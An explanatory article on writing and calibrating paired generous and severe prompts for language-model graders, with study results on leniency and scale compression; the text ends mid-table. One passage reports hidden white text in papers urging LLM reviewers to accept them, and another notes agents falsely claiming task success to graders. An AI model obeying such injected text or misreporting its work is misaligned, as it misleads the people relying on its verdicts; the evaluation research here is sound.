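# Paired generous and severe prompts for language-model graders: writing them, combining their scores and checking them against human raters

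## What a generous and severe prompt pair is

Language models produce far more text than people can read and mark, so developers now use other language models for much of the marking. A model that scores or classifies an output is called a grader, or in some of the literature an LLM (large language model) judge or LLM evaluator. The grader follows a written prompt, which usually contains a rubric (the criteria and a description of what each score means). The prompt may also contain a stance, which sets how generous or severe the grader should be. A generous and severe prompt pair is two grading prompts with the same rubric and opposite stances. The generous prompt instructs the grader to focus on strengths or give the output the benefit of the doubt, while the severe prompt instructs it to focus on serious faults or resolve doubts against the output. A prompt with neither stance is neutral.

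Suppose a student's essay has a clear thesis, an unfocused paragraph and one claim with no evidence behind it, and is graded from 1 to 5. Under the generous prompt, the grader writes that the argument is easy to follow and gives a 4. Under the severe prompt, the same model writes that a central claim lacks support and gives a 2. Both comments are true, and the two-point gap comes entirely from the stance each prompt sets. Real prompts can be blunter than "be generous". *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of strict and lenient graders, includes a lenient prompt for Korean essays with the rule "If there are no obvious flaws, score that criterion 3 or above". The same prompt allows a 4 despite partial weaknesses but forbids the grader to invent strengths.

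### How a grader arrives at a verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define grading as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the context around it, including the prompt, and ⊕ joins the two into one text. P is the model's probability distribution over continuations of that text, and E is the resulting evaluation. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token, including a score such as 4, depends on all the text before it. Since the stance is part of C, it changes the probabilities of both the score and any comments the grader writes first. A grader told to find faults will list them, and a score that follows such a list is likely to be low.

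A grader's evaluation can be a score, a yes/no verdict or a pairwise comparison. Scores commonly run from 1 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and sometimes continuously from 0 to 100. A yes/no verdict answers a question such as whether an article supports a given sentence. In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs and may be allowed to call a tie. A generous or severe stance can change a score or the amount of evidence that a "yes" requires. It has much less effect on a pairwise comparison, because it applies to both outputs alike. An exception is the four-option format that Gu and colleagues describe, where the grader must say whether a tie is between two good outputs or two bad ones.

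### Stances, questions and contexts

People use the phrase "positive and negative prompts" for three different arrangements, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

A generous and severe pair proper consists of two prompts that take opposite stances on the same rubric. Teams use different names for the two prompts. *Beyond Rating* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written reviews of scientific papers, pairs a strict prompt with a "neutral" one. The strict prompt tells the model to act as a tough academic reviewer and suppress an AI's natural tendency to encourage. The neutral prompt serves as the generous one, since the paper describes it as the more lenient approach.

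A generous 4 and a severe 2 don't contradict each other, because the two prompts ask for different things. Logically opposite questions, such as "Is this reply toxic?" and "Is this reply non-toxic?", ask about the same fact, so a consistent grader answers yes to exactly one of them. *FramingQA* (2026) gives an example of inconsistent answers from the sorting of legal queries. The query does belong under courts, but the model answers yes both to "Is this a courts question?" and, wrongly, to "This is not a courts question, correct?" A tendency to answer yes whichever way a question is put is called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for it by wording one question five ways. The neutral wording offers a choice, such as whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void". Another wording asks whether the clause is valid, and another asks whether the model agrees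 that it is. More answers of "yes" than of "Valid" would point to acquiescence.

With opposite contexts, the model gives no verdict at all. The evaluator takes a finished output y, places it after a context that calls for good work (c+) and again after one that calls for bad work (c−), and computes

log P(y | c+) − log P(y | c−).

A positive result means the model would have been more likely to write this text when asked for good work. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and the model never writes out a grade.

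### Level, slope and noise

A simple model separates the ways in which a grader can be wrong:

score = level + slope × quality + noise

Here, an output's quality means how many points its human reference score, usually an average over several people, is above or below that of the average output. A grader's level is the score it gives an average output, and its slope is the number of points it adds for each point of quality. Its noise, or unreliability, is the variation in its scores that is unrelated to quality. A grader that agreed perfectly with the human raters would have a level equal to their average score, a slope of 1 and no noise. Leniency is a level above the human average, and severity is a level below it. Scale compression is a slope well under 1, which means that outputs of different quality get nearly the same score.

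Suppose human raters score three essays at 2, 3 and 4, so that their qualities are −1, 0 and +1. If the slope is 0.5 under both prompts, and the level is 3.8 under the generous prompt and 2.4 under the severe one, then without noise the generous scores are 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3, and the severe scores are 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9. With a pass mark of 3, every essay passes under the generous prompt and none passes under the severe one, but the order is the same. The level cancels when one essay's score is subtracted from another's, leaving only slope × difference in quality + difference in noise. Changing only the level therefore cannot improve or damage a ranking, or a correlation with human scores. It changes the grader's operating point, meaning how strict the grader is overall.

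Discrimination, the ability to separate better outputs from worse ones, depends on both slope and noise. Suppose the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point. A grader with a slope of 1 then puts two essays that are one point apart in the right order about 92% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, it does so about 76% of the time.

A second prompt is useful only if stance changes more than the level of the scores, because subtracting a constant from the neutral prompt's scores would change the level just as well. Rounding is one possible reason to use a pair. In whole points, the generous scores above become 3, 4 and 4, and the severe scores become 2, 2 and 3. The generous prompt ties the two better essays and the severe prompt ties the two worse ones, so each preserves a distinction that the other loses. Stance can also change the slope, sometimes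 for the worse. The Korean prompt's floor of 3 raises the scores of weak essays without obvious flaws but not those of strong ones, which compresses the scale.

### Framing and balanced questionnaires

Psychologists studied the effects of opposite wordings long before people wrote prompts for language models. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described framing effects as "Shifts of preference when the same problem is framed in different ways", a definition that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses in its tests. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem offers two programmes for fighting a disease, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. Most participants preferred the certain option when the outcomes were stated as people saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes were stated as people who would die. *Challenging the appearance of machine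 intelligence* (2023) gave chatbots a version of this problem in the first wording and then the second. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found a similar effect when people rated a product instead of choosing between options, with ground beef rated more favourably as "75% lean" than as "25% fat".

The analogy with grading prompts is imperfect. Lean and fat percentages describe the same beef, so a consistent judge should ignore the wording. Generous and severe prompts give the grader different instructions, so a grader that returned identical scores under both would be ignoring them.

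Some survey respondents agree with almost anything, a habit called acquiescence. Survey designers correct for it by wording some items positively ("I enjoy my work") and others negatively ("I dread going to work"), then reversing the scores on the negative items before averaging. If a respondent's satisfaction is q and the habit of agreeing adds t to every answer, the positive item yields q + t and the negative item −q + t. Half the difference is q, because t cancels.

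Averaging the scores from a generous and a severe prompt does not guarantee that their biases cancel. The reason for averaging is that quality moves both scores in the same direction, while stance moves them apart. If the generous prompt scores g above the human average and the severe prompt scores h below it, the mean of the two scores is off by (g − h)/2, which is zero only when g and h are equal. If the neutral prompt is already too lenient and the two stances shift its score up and down by equal amounts, the average equals the neutral score and keeps the leniency that the pair was meant to remove.

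### The AI Scientist's reviewer prompts

One such pair was written for judging research papers. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own manuscript with a language model. The reviewer fills in the review form used by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, giving an overall score from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject. The system prompt in *The AI Scientist* (2024) instructs the model to be critical and cautious in its decision, and to mark down and reject a paper if it is bad or if the model is "unsure". The paper describes no other stance for the reviewer, so severity is the published default. Its experiments on the reviewer vary self-reflection, worked examples and the number of reviews, but not the stance.

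*TINYSCIENTIST* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a lighter framework for automated research, reprints the severe prompt word for word next to a generous one, which tells the reviewer to give a paper good scores and accept it if it is "good or you are unsure". A base version has neither clause. All three ask the reviewer to be critical and cautious. The generous and severe prompts differ in how the reviewer should decide when unsure, and neither gives it a reason to accept a paper it finds plainly bad.

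Severe wording did not by itself make a reviewer severe. The 2024 team tried several models on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, another large machine learning conference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected. GPT-4o-mini accepted 1% of those, but it also rejected 94% of the papers that the conference had accepted. When the team set its own cut-offs, a score of 8 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, the two models wrongly accepted 20% and 22% of papers and wrongly rejected 61% and 60%. The models had differed mainly in how high they scored papers, and new thresholds corrected this without a new prompt. An outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found that the system's reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts that the system had generated. Either a severe reviewer or weak papers could explain this result.

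*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, drops the stance clause. Its reviewer runs five independent reviews and then a meta-review, in which the model plays the area chair who makes the final decision. The individual reviewers' system prompt now contains only the role of an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. The request to be critical and cautious remains in the area chair's prompt.

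This time the team did compare the two stances. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports results for the model o4-mini with the base prompt, with an added instruction encouraging acceptance when uncertain, and with one encouraging rejection when uncertain:

| Reviewer prompt | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
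|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accept when uncertain | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The team saw no meaningful improvement from either addition and kept the base prompt. The severe instruction raised plain accuracy by nine points, but about 65% of the papers were rejections, which favors a reviewer that leans towards rejecting. Balanced accuracy, which weights accepted and rejected papers equally, barely changed. The severe instruction led to fewer bad acceptances but more wrong rejections, and an editor who mainly fears bad acceptances might still prefer it.

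The generous result is harder to interpret. The generous instruction moved the operating point a long way, but the table doesn't show whether it also made the ranking worse, even though AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.56. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is meant to measure how well a reviewer ranks accepted papers above rejected ones across all possible thresholds. In all three rows, however, it matches, to within rounding, the average of the two rates of correct decisions, which is the value one gets from the accept-or-reject decisions alone, without the scores behind them. A reviewer could therefore rank every paper perfectly and still get 0.56 by setting its bar far too low.

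Running five reviews and a meta-review, a way to reduce noise, was the only change that improved every measure, though the error margins of about 0.1 overlap. On papers from 2017 to 2024, the final reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for human committees judging a different set of papers. With no instruction about doubtful cases, the reviewer was far more lenient than the people it was built to imitate. It wrongly accepted 45% of rejected papers, compared with 17% for humans, and wrongly rejected 17% of accepted papers, compared with 52% for humans.

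## What a neutral grader gets wrong: leniency and compressed scales

People usually write a prompt pair to correct either leniency, like that of the AI Scientist's final reviewer, or scale compression. Before writing the pair, a developer should check for both faults using a sample of outputs that people have already scored, because some graders have only one of them and others are too harsh.

### Measuring leniency

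For numerical scores, the measure of leniency is the grader's score minus the human reference score, averaged over outputs. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a sample of 100 outputs is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.16 points.

Yes/no verdicts need two figures. The acceptance rate is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and the catch rate is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two, so when bad outputs are rare, it can be high even if the grader misses most of them.

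Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found such a fault and named it agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a different paper from the Korean essay study with the same main title. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 classify the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 models.

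Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the fault barely affected accuracy. A grader that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5%.

Jain and colleagues write the share of outputs that a grader accepts as

share accepted = g × acceptance rate + (1 − g) × (1 − catch rate),

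where g is the share of outputs that are really good. With g at 92.5%, the same grader accepts 94% of outputs, an overestimate of two points. With g at 50% it accepts 86%, an overestimate of 36 points. A correction worked out on a strong model's outputs would therefore be far too small for a weak model's.

If 7.5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 bad ones, which is too few to tell a catch rate of 25% from one of 40%. To estimate the catch rate, it is better to collect bad outputs deliberately.

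The two rates also show how much of the problem a change of stance could fix. In a model of leniency from *Judging the Judges* (2024), the grader applies the criteria correctly to a share p of outputs. It judges the rest without regard to quality, calling them correct with probability q. It follows that

acceptance rate = p + (1 − p)q

catch rate = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and so p = acceptance rate + catch rate − 1. For rates of 96% and 25%, p is 21% and q is about 95%. A severe prompt that lowered q to 50% and left p alone would raise the catch rate to about 60%, but the acceptance rate would fall to 60% as well. To do better than that, the prompt has to raise p, for instance by getting the grader to look at evidence it had ignored.

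Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate in the feedback study, 53.5%, and the lowest acceptance rate, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two rates. But its p is 37% under the model above, so it was both stricter and better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

### Where leniency comes from

Sometimes a grader is lenient because it accepts claims without checking them. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest graders. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success tended to pass. Telling such a grader to be severe may help less than telling it to check the screenshots.

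A prompt with no stance can also make a grader lenient. Many grading prompts include a few worked examples with their verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of accepted answers among these examples, using two sets of questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the grader accepted 86% of answers on one set and 83% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection left the grader within 1.5 points of the consensus. Anyone who finds a neutral prompt lenient should count the acceptances and rejections among its examples before adding a severe prompt to compensate.

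### Graders that are harsher than people

Leniency is common but not universal. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three collections of student essays. The prompts addressed the model as an expert essay grader without asking it to be generous or severe. One collection, ELLIPSE, has 6,482 essays by learners of English, each scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. When the prompt gave only the names of the traits and the scale, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar 1.04 points below the human raters and conventions 1.05 points below, but cohesion only 0.12 points below. In another collection, it scored content 0.18 points above the human raters.

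Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models held the essays to a native speaker's standard because the prompt didn't say who had written them, but they did not test this. If they are right, adding a sentence about the writers to the prompt would work better than telling the model to grade generously, because generous grading would also raise the cohesion scores, which were already about right.

Adding the full rubric also changed the level of the scores, but the direction varied. Llama 3.1 70B's average difference went from −0.39 to −0.05 on essays with a single overall score, but from −0.12 to −0.55 on cohesion in ELLIPSE. So a measurement of leniency holds only for the exact prompt used.

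The same study measured how many human-scored essays it takes to detect a bias. The sample grew by five essays at a time until a 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. The median was 5 essays in two of the collections and 10 in the third. The hardest case needed 1,460, but its bias was too small to matter much. Five is optimistic, because intervals computed from five scores tend to be too narrow and the procedure stops the first time an interval excludes zero.

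Models differ much more in how high they score than in how well they agree with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The average scores of the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart, yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing a model with another version shifted scores by up to 133 points, so a correction for one version can be wrong for the next.

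Even the direction of the errors can depend on the model. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to one under one prompt and 20 to one under another.

Recent models still show these differences. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models compare answers to very hard questions with the verified solutions. The graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer varied by up to 56 percentage points between models. Detailed prompts lowered that share by 29 points. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the verdict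 treated as correct was the one that at least 90% of the grader set-ups had given. An error that nearly all of them shared would therefore count as a success.

### Compressed scales

*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025) examines both faults in reviews of conference papers. The sample was 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024, with 25 accepted and 25 rejected from each conference each year. Three small models, all now old, reviewed every paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The baseline prompt was not purely neutral, because it asked for a "rigorous" reviewer, told the model to reject unsound papers outright, and hinted that its verdicts should match the conference's acceptance rate.

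People's average scores ran from 1 to 9, while the models' mostly stayed between 3 and 7. For each conference and year, the study tested whether accepted papers had scored differently from rejected ones. It found a difference in people's scores all eight times, but found none in the models' scores in 15 of 24 cases (62.5%). The last column below gives the chance that an accepted paper scored higher than a rejected one, with ties counting as half. It comes from dividing the study's test statistics by the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, then averaging over the eight tests.

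| Reviewer | ICLR mean (standard deviation) | NeurIPS mean (standard deviation) | Tests passed, of 8 | Accepted paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.70 (1.33) | 5.42 (0.97) | 8 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 (0.83) | 5.50 (0.83) | 2 | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 (0.87) | 4.87 (1.17) | 5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (1.11) | 4.88 (1.01) | 2 | 59% |

GPT-4o mini's average scores were within 0.2 points of people's, so a check for leniency would have found almost nothing wrong, but the model was the worst of the three at separating accepted from rejected papers.

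A narrow spread of scores is not a reliable sign that a grader is poor at telling papers apart, because random variation widens the spread just as real distinctions do. On NeurIPS papers, both Gemini models spread their scores at least as widely as people did. On ICLR papers, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a standard deviation of only 0.87 but passed three of the four tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 1.11 and passed one.

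The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The conferences used these same human reviews in making their decisions, so human scores were bound to separate the two groups. Each test also had only 50 papers, so failing it does not prove that a model's scores don't differ between the groups. Even so, 57% to 63% is not far above the 50% that random scores would give.

The study also had a negative condition, but it is poor evidence about severe prompts because it told the models to recommend rejection and give a low score, not to read strictly. The averages of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points, and their scores bunched together even more. Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation on ICLR papers dropped from 1.11 to 0.44. Bonifazi and colleagues do not report whether accepted papers still scored higher than rejected ones under this prompt.

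The study also had no matching generous prompt. Its positive condition instead used white text hidden in the paper to urge the reviewer to accept it. This raised GPT-4o mini's average score by about 0.3 points and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In one case GPT-4o mini detected the hidden text and gave the paper a 1.

### Detecting compression

The most direct check is to group outputs into bands by their human reference score and compute the average difference between the grader's scores and the human scores in each band. A lenient grader scores too high by about the same amount in every band, while a compressed one scores the weakest outputs too high and the strongest too low. The slope of a line fitted to the grader's scores against the human scores measures compression as a single number.

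A slope under 1 does not prove compression, because noise in the human scores also flattens the line. A fairer standard is the slope a second human rater would get. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calculated that a grader as noisy as one human rater would have a slope above 0.50 on the ELLIPSE essays, and concluded that the models compressed the scale.

Counting how often a grader uses each score is easier but can mislead, because a shortage of high scores can come from either compression or severity. In the same study, 36% of the human labels were at levels 4 and 5, while each grader in one group of five put at most 9.3% of its scores for any trait at those levels. These graders had both faults. They also used level 1 far more often than people did, which is a sign of severity.

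Some graders exaggerate differences instead. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a grader with one human rater on 20 pairs of raw and cleaned-up code samples. The two ranked the samples similarly, but the gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large in the grader's scores as in the rater's. With only one rater, we can't tell which was wrong.

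### Why compression costs more than leniency

Suppose people score five essays from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale. One grader scores every essay two points too high. Another has the right average, but its scores rise by only 0.3 points for each point the human scores rise, and it rounds them to whole points.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Lenient grader | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
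| Compressed grader | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Subtracting 2 fully corrects the lenient grader's scores. Stretching the compressed grader's scores, by dividing each one's distance from 5 by 0.3, gives 1.7, 5, 5, 5 and 8.3. The lowest and highest scores are now too extreme, and B, C and D are still tied. Someone who wanted the best two essays would get E and have to pick the other at random from those three, because no calculation on these scores can separate them. If the grader didn't round its scores, stretching would work in principle, but it would also multiply any noise by more than three.

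Real graders produce many such ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had already preferred one, and had models rate each response separately on a 1–5 scale. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

Leniency can itself cause ties at the top of the scale. If the generous grader above read essays that deserved 8, 9 and 10, it would have to give all three a 10, and subtracting 2 would turn them all into 8s. A severe prompt can help because lower scores leave room to show the differences.

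Correcting a grader's level takes little human work. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could remove. In the worst case, the correction cut the share of students the grader wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The remaining error came from each model's own disagreements with people about individual essays.

### Repairs that need only one prompt

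When a grader gives two essays the same score, its probabilities can still distinguish them. Suppose it gives one essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a grader's most likely score with using the weighted average of its scores, on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, tasks and prompt formats. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one test set, and the weighted average picked the right response in 72% of those ties. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B,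 the figures were 35% and 69%. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs.

The method works less well when the grader writes an explanation before giving a score. By the end of the explanation, the model puts most of its probability on one score, so averaging changes little. In the same test set, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was typically 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. Reasoning models probably benefit less for the same reason, since they always reason before answering.

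If a provider does not reveal probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times and average the answers. Neither this nor averaging over the probabilities corrects the overall level of the scores. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a grader's scores more stable but did not bring them to human-level accuracy.

The scale also needs to be chosen before writing a pair. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. Unusual ranges caused the most trouble because the grader favored familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling it to give the maximum to a perfect answer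 cut the share of large shifts from 65% to 3% on mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% on open-ended requests.

These were mainly changes in the overall level of the scores. When GPT-5-mini graded eight models on six of the scales, it ranked them in the same order each time. But on an ordinary 0–5 scale, it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. Many of the answers were correct and deserved that score, but a scale used this way cannot rank good answers against each other.

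It is less clear whether a finer scale helps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity with human averages. Scales of 0–1 and 0–100 had an average error of 0.44 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale, compared with 0.55 for the coarser scales. On a scale from −3 to 3, graders overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which drew on six benchmarks, found that models agreed with people best on a 0–5 scale. Since the studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, it is safest to try both a coarse and a fine scale on the human-scored sample used to check for leniency.

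## Writing the two prompts

After choosing a scale, a developer should write most of the grading prompt once and use it in both the generous and severe versions. The gap between the two scores is meaningful only if the difference in stance alone explains it. If the severe version also has a stricter rubric or more worked examples, nobody can tell whether the stance or one of those changes lowered the score.

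### What to share and what to change

| Part of the prompt | In the two versions | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and score descriptions | Identical | Different criteria would measure different things |
| Scale, labels and order of the scores | Identical | Each can shift scores without any change of stance |
| Worked examples and reference answers | Identical | They can pull scores towards the ones they show |
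| Output format | Identical | Explaining before scoring can change the score |
| Length and layout | As close as possible | Detailed prompts often make graders stricter |
| Role | May differ | A supportive teacher or a demanding examiner |
| Starting assumption | May differ | The essay is sound, or the essay has faults |
| What to search for | May differ | Strengths or faults |
| What to do when unsure | May differ | Give the higher score or the lower one |
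| Minimum and maximum scores | May differ, but leave them out if possible | They set the score directly |

### The Korean essay prompts

*Beyond Consensus*, the study behind the Korean essay prompt with a floor of 3, prints both of its prompts in full. They have the same criteria (content, organization and expression), score descriptions and output format, but differ in these ways:

| Part | Severe prompt | Generous prompt |
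|---|---|---|
| Role | Scores "very strictly and conservatively" | Scores while "fairly recognizing" potential and strengths |
| Starting assumption | The essay has flaws | None |
| Search | Accept only strengths that the text confirms | Look actively for positive potential |
| Limit | Without specific evidence, 3 or below | Without obvious flaws, 3 or above |
| Other score rules | Consider 1 or 2 for a major flaw; give 4 or 5 only for clear strengths | Consider 4 despite partial weaknesses |
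| Guard | None against invented flaws | Do not invent strengths |

One way to sort these lines is to imagine asking the grader for comments but no score. The role, the starting assumption and the search instruction would still change what it wrote, so they affect what it pays attention to. The limits and the other score rules would have almost no effect, because they mainly set the score.

Prompts that dictate scores can defeat the purpose of using a pair. If the cap and the floor always applied, the severe prompt would return the lower of the neutral score and 3, and the generous prompt would return the higher. Their average would be (neutral score + 3)/2, so an essay that deserves a 5 would average 4 and one that deserves a 1 would average 2. The pair would only halve each score's distance from 3, which a line of code could do to the neutral scores. The effect is weaker in practice because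 the real limits apply only under certain conditions.

The severe prompt's cap also changes the rubric more than the generous prompt's floor does. In the rubric, a 3 means a mix of strengths and weaknesses and a 2 means major flaws, so an essay without obvious flaws should already get at least a 3, and the floor mostly repeats this. The rubric also allows a 4 for an essay that generally meets the criterion with minor weaknesses, but the severe prompt allows that 4 only if the essay also has specific, clear strengths. This may be one reason the severe prompt moved scores much further than the generous one did.

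Both prompts also tell the grader not to credit strengths that are missing from the essay, but neither tells it not to invent flaws.

The neutral prompt differs from the other two in more than stance. Only the neutral prompt tells the grader to use the full range from 1 to 5 and to judge each criterion independently, so some of the difference between neutral and severe scores could come from these rules. It also warns against giving high scores on a general impression, but not against giving low ones. For the study's other task, scoring summaries of news articles, the neutral prompt describes the grader as "strict and consistent", an asymmetry that the team acknowledges.

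### A better-matched pair

A closer match would put the following instructions in every version:

> Use the whole scale from 1 to 5 and judge each criterion separately. Support each point you list with a quotation, or say exactly what is missing. Do not invent strengths or faults. If you find nothing to list, write "none". Then score the whole essay against the rubric, not only the points you listed.

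Only two more lines would depend on the stance:

| | Generous | Neutral | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | List up to three strengths. | List up to three strengths or faults. | List up to three faults. |
| Doubt | If torn between two adjacent scores, give the higher. | If torn between two adjacent scores, give the better fit. | If torn between two adjacent scores, give the lower. |

Both prompts still allow a 5 for an excellent essay and a 1 for a terrible one. The search line changes what the grader notices. The doubt line, which works like the AI Scientist's instructions for unsure reviewers, changes only borderline scores. The wording "up to three" matters because a grader that must name exactly three faults will name three even in a flawless essay.

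This wording is untested. A model may react more strongly to "faults" than to "strengths", so symmetrical wording may not have symmetrical effects, but it does make the result easier to interpret. If the gap between the scores is too small, the developer can strengthen the doubt line in both versions instead of adding a cap to one.

A few checks catch most mismatches:

- Delete the stance lines from both versions. The remaining text should be the same, character for character.
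- In one version, swap "strengths" for "faults" and "higher" for "lower". The result should be the other version.
- Look for numbers in the stance lines. A number there usually sets a score.
- Count the words, rules and examples in each version, including the neutral one.
- Make sure every version forbids both invented strengths and invented faults.

### Length and layout

The word count belongs on that list because longer prompts tend to produce stricter graders. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built their 60 graders of answers to very hard questions by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The shortest prompt was a bare instruction. The middle one added guidance and four examples, and the longest had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. The share of errors that were wrong acceptances, which the study calls leniency, fell from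 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 73.3% with the middle one and 52.4% with the longest.

Such a share can fall because wrong acceptances become rarer or because wrong rejections become more common. Multiplying it by the number of errors shows that both happened:

| Prompt | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| Middle | 283 | 103 | 96.8% |
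| Longest | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |

The longest prompt cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and tripled wrong rejections. Nine of the ten models, all but Claude Sonnet 5, became stricter by the study's measure.

But the longest prompt also had stricter rules. Under them, the grader marks a whole response false if it contains one critical error or omits one part of a multi-part answer. The grader must also check the reasoning behind a correct final answer. The study therefore can't show whether length alone makes a grader strict. Testing that would require adding the same amount of text without the strict rules. Until that is done, it is safest to match every extra rule in the severe prompt with one of similar length in the generous prompt.

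Layout can matter as much as content, so a generous prompt in flowing prose and a severe one in bullet points would differ in more than stance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open-weight models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions from 1 to 10. They measured root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives large misses extra weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B's error was 2.07 points with the official NeurIPS reviewer guidelines in the prompt, and 3.08 after ChatGPT rewrote the same guidelines as bulleted commands. The other two models also did worse with the rewritten NeurIPS guidelines, but all three did better with a rewritten version of the guidelines from ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology.

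### Order, labels and reference answers

Small changes in how the rubric is presented also change scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying this after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a grader for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They had five models score responses from 1 to 5, then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. The table shows the share of scores that changed for the most and least stable models, on 2,780 responses from the BiGGen Bench benchmark.

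| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scores from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Describe the scores in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Use letters A to E instead of numbers | 18% | 31% |
| Use Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |
| Add a reference answer worth 5 | 46% | 36% |

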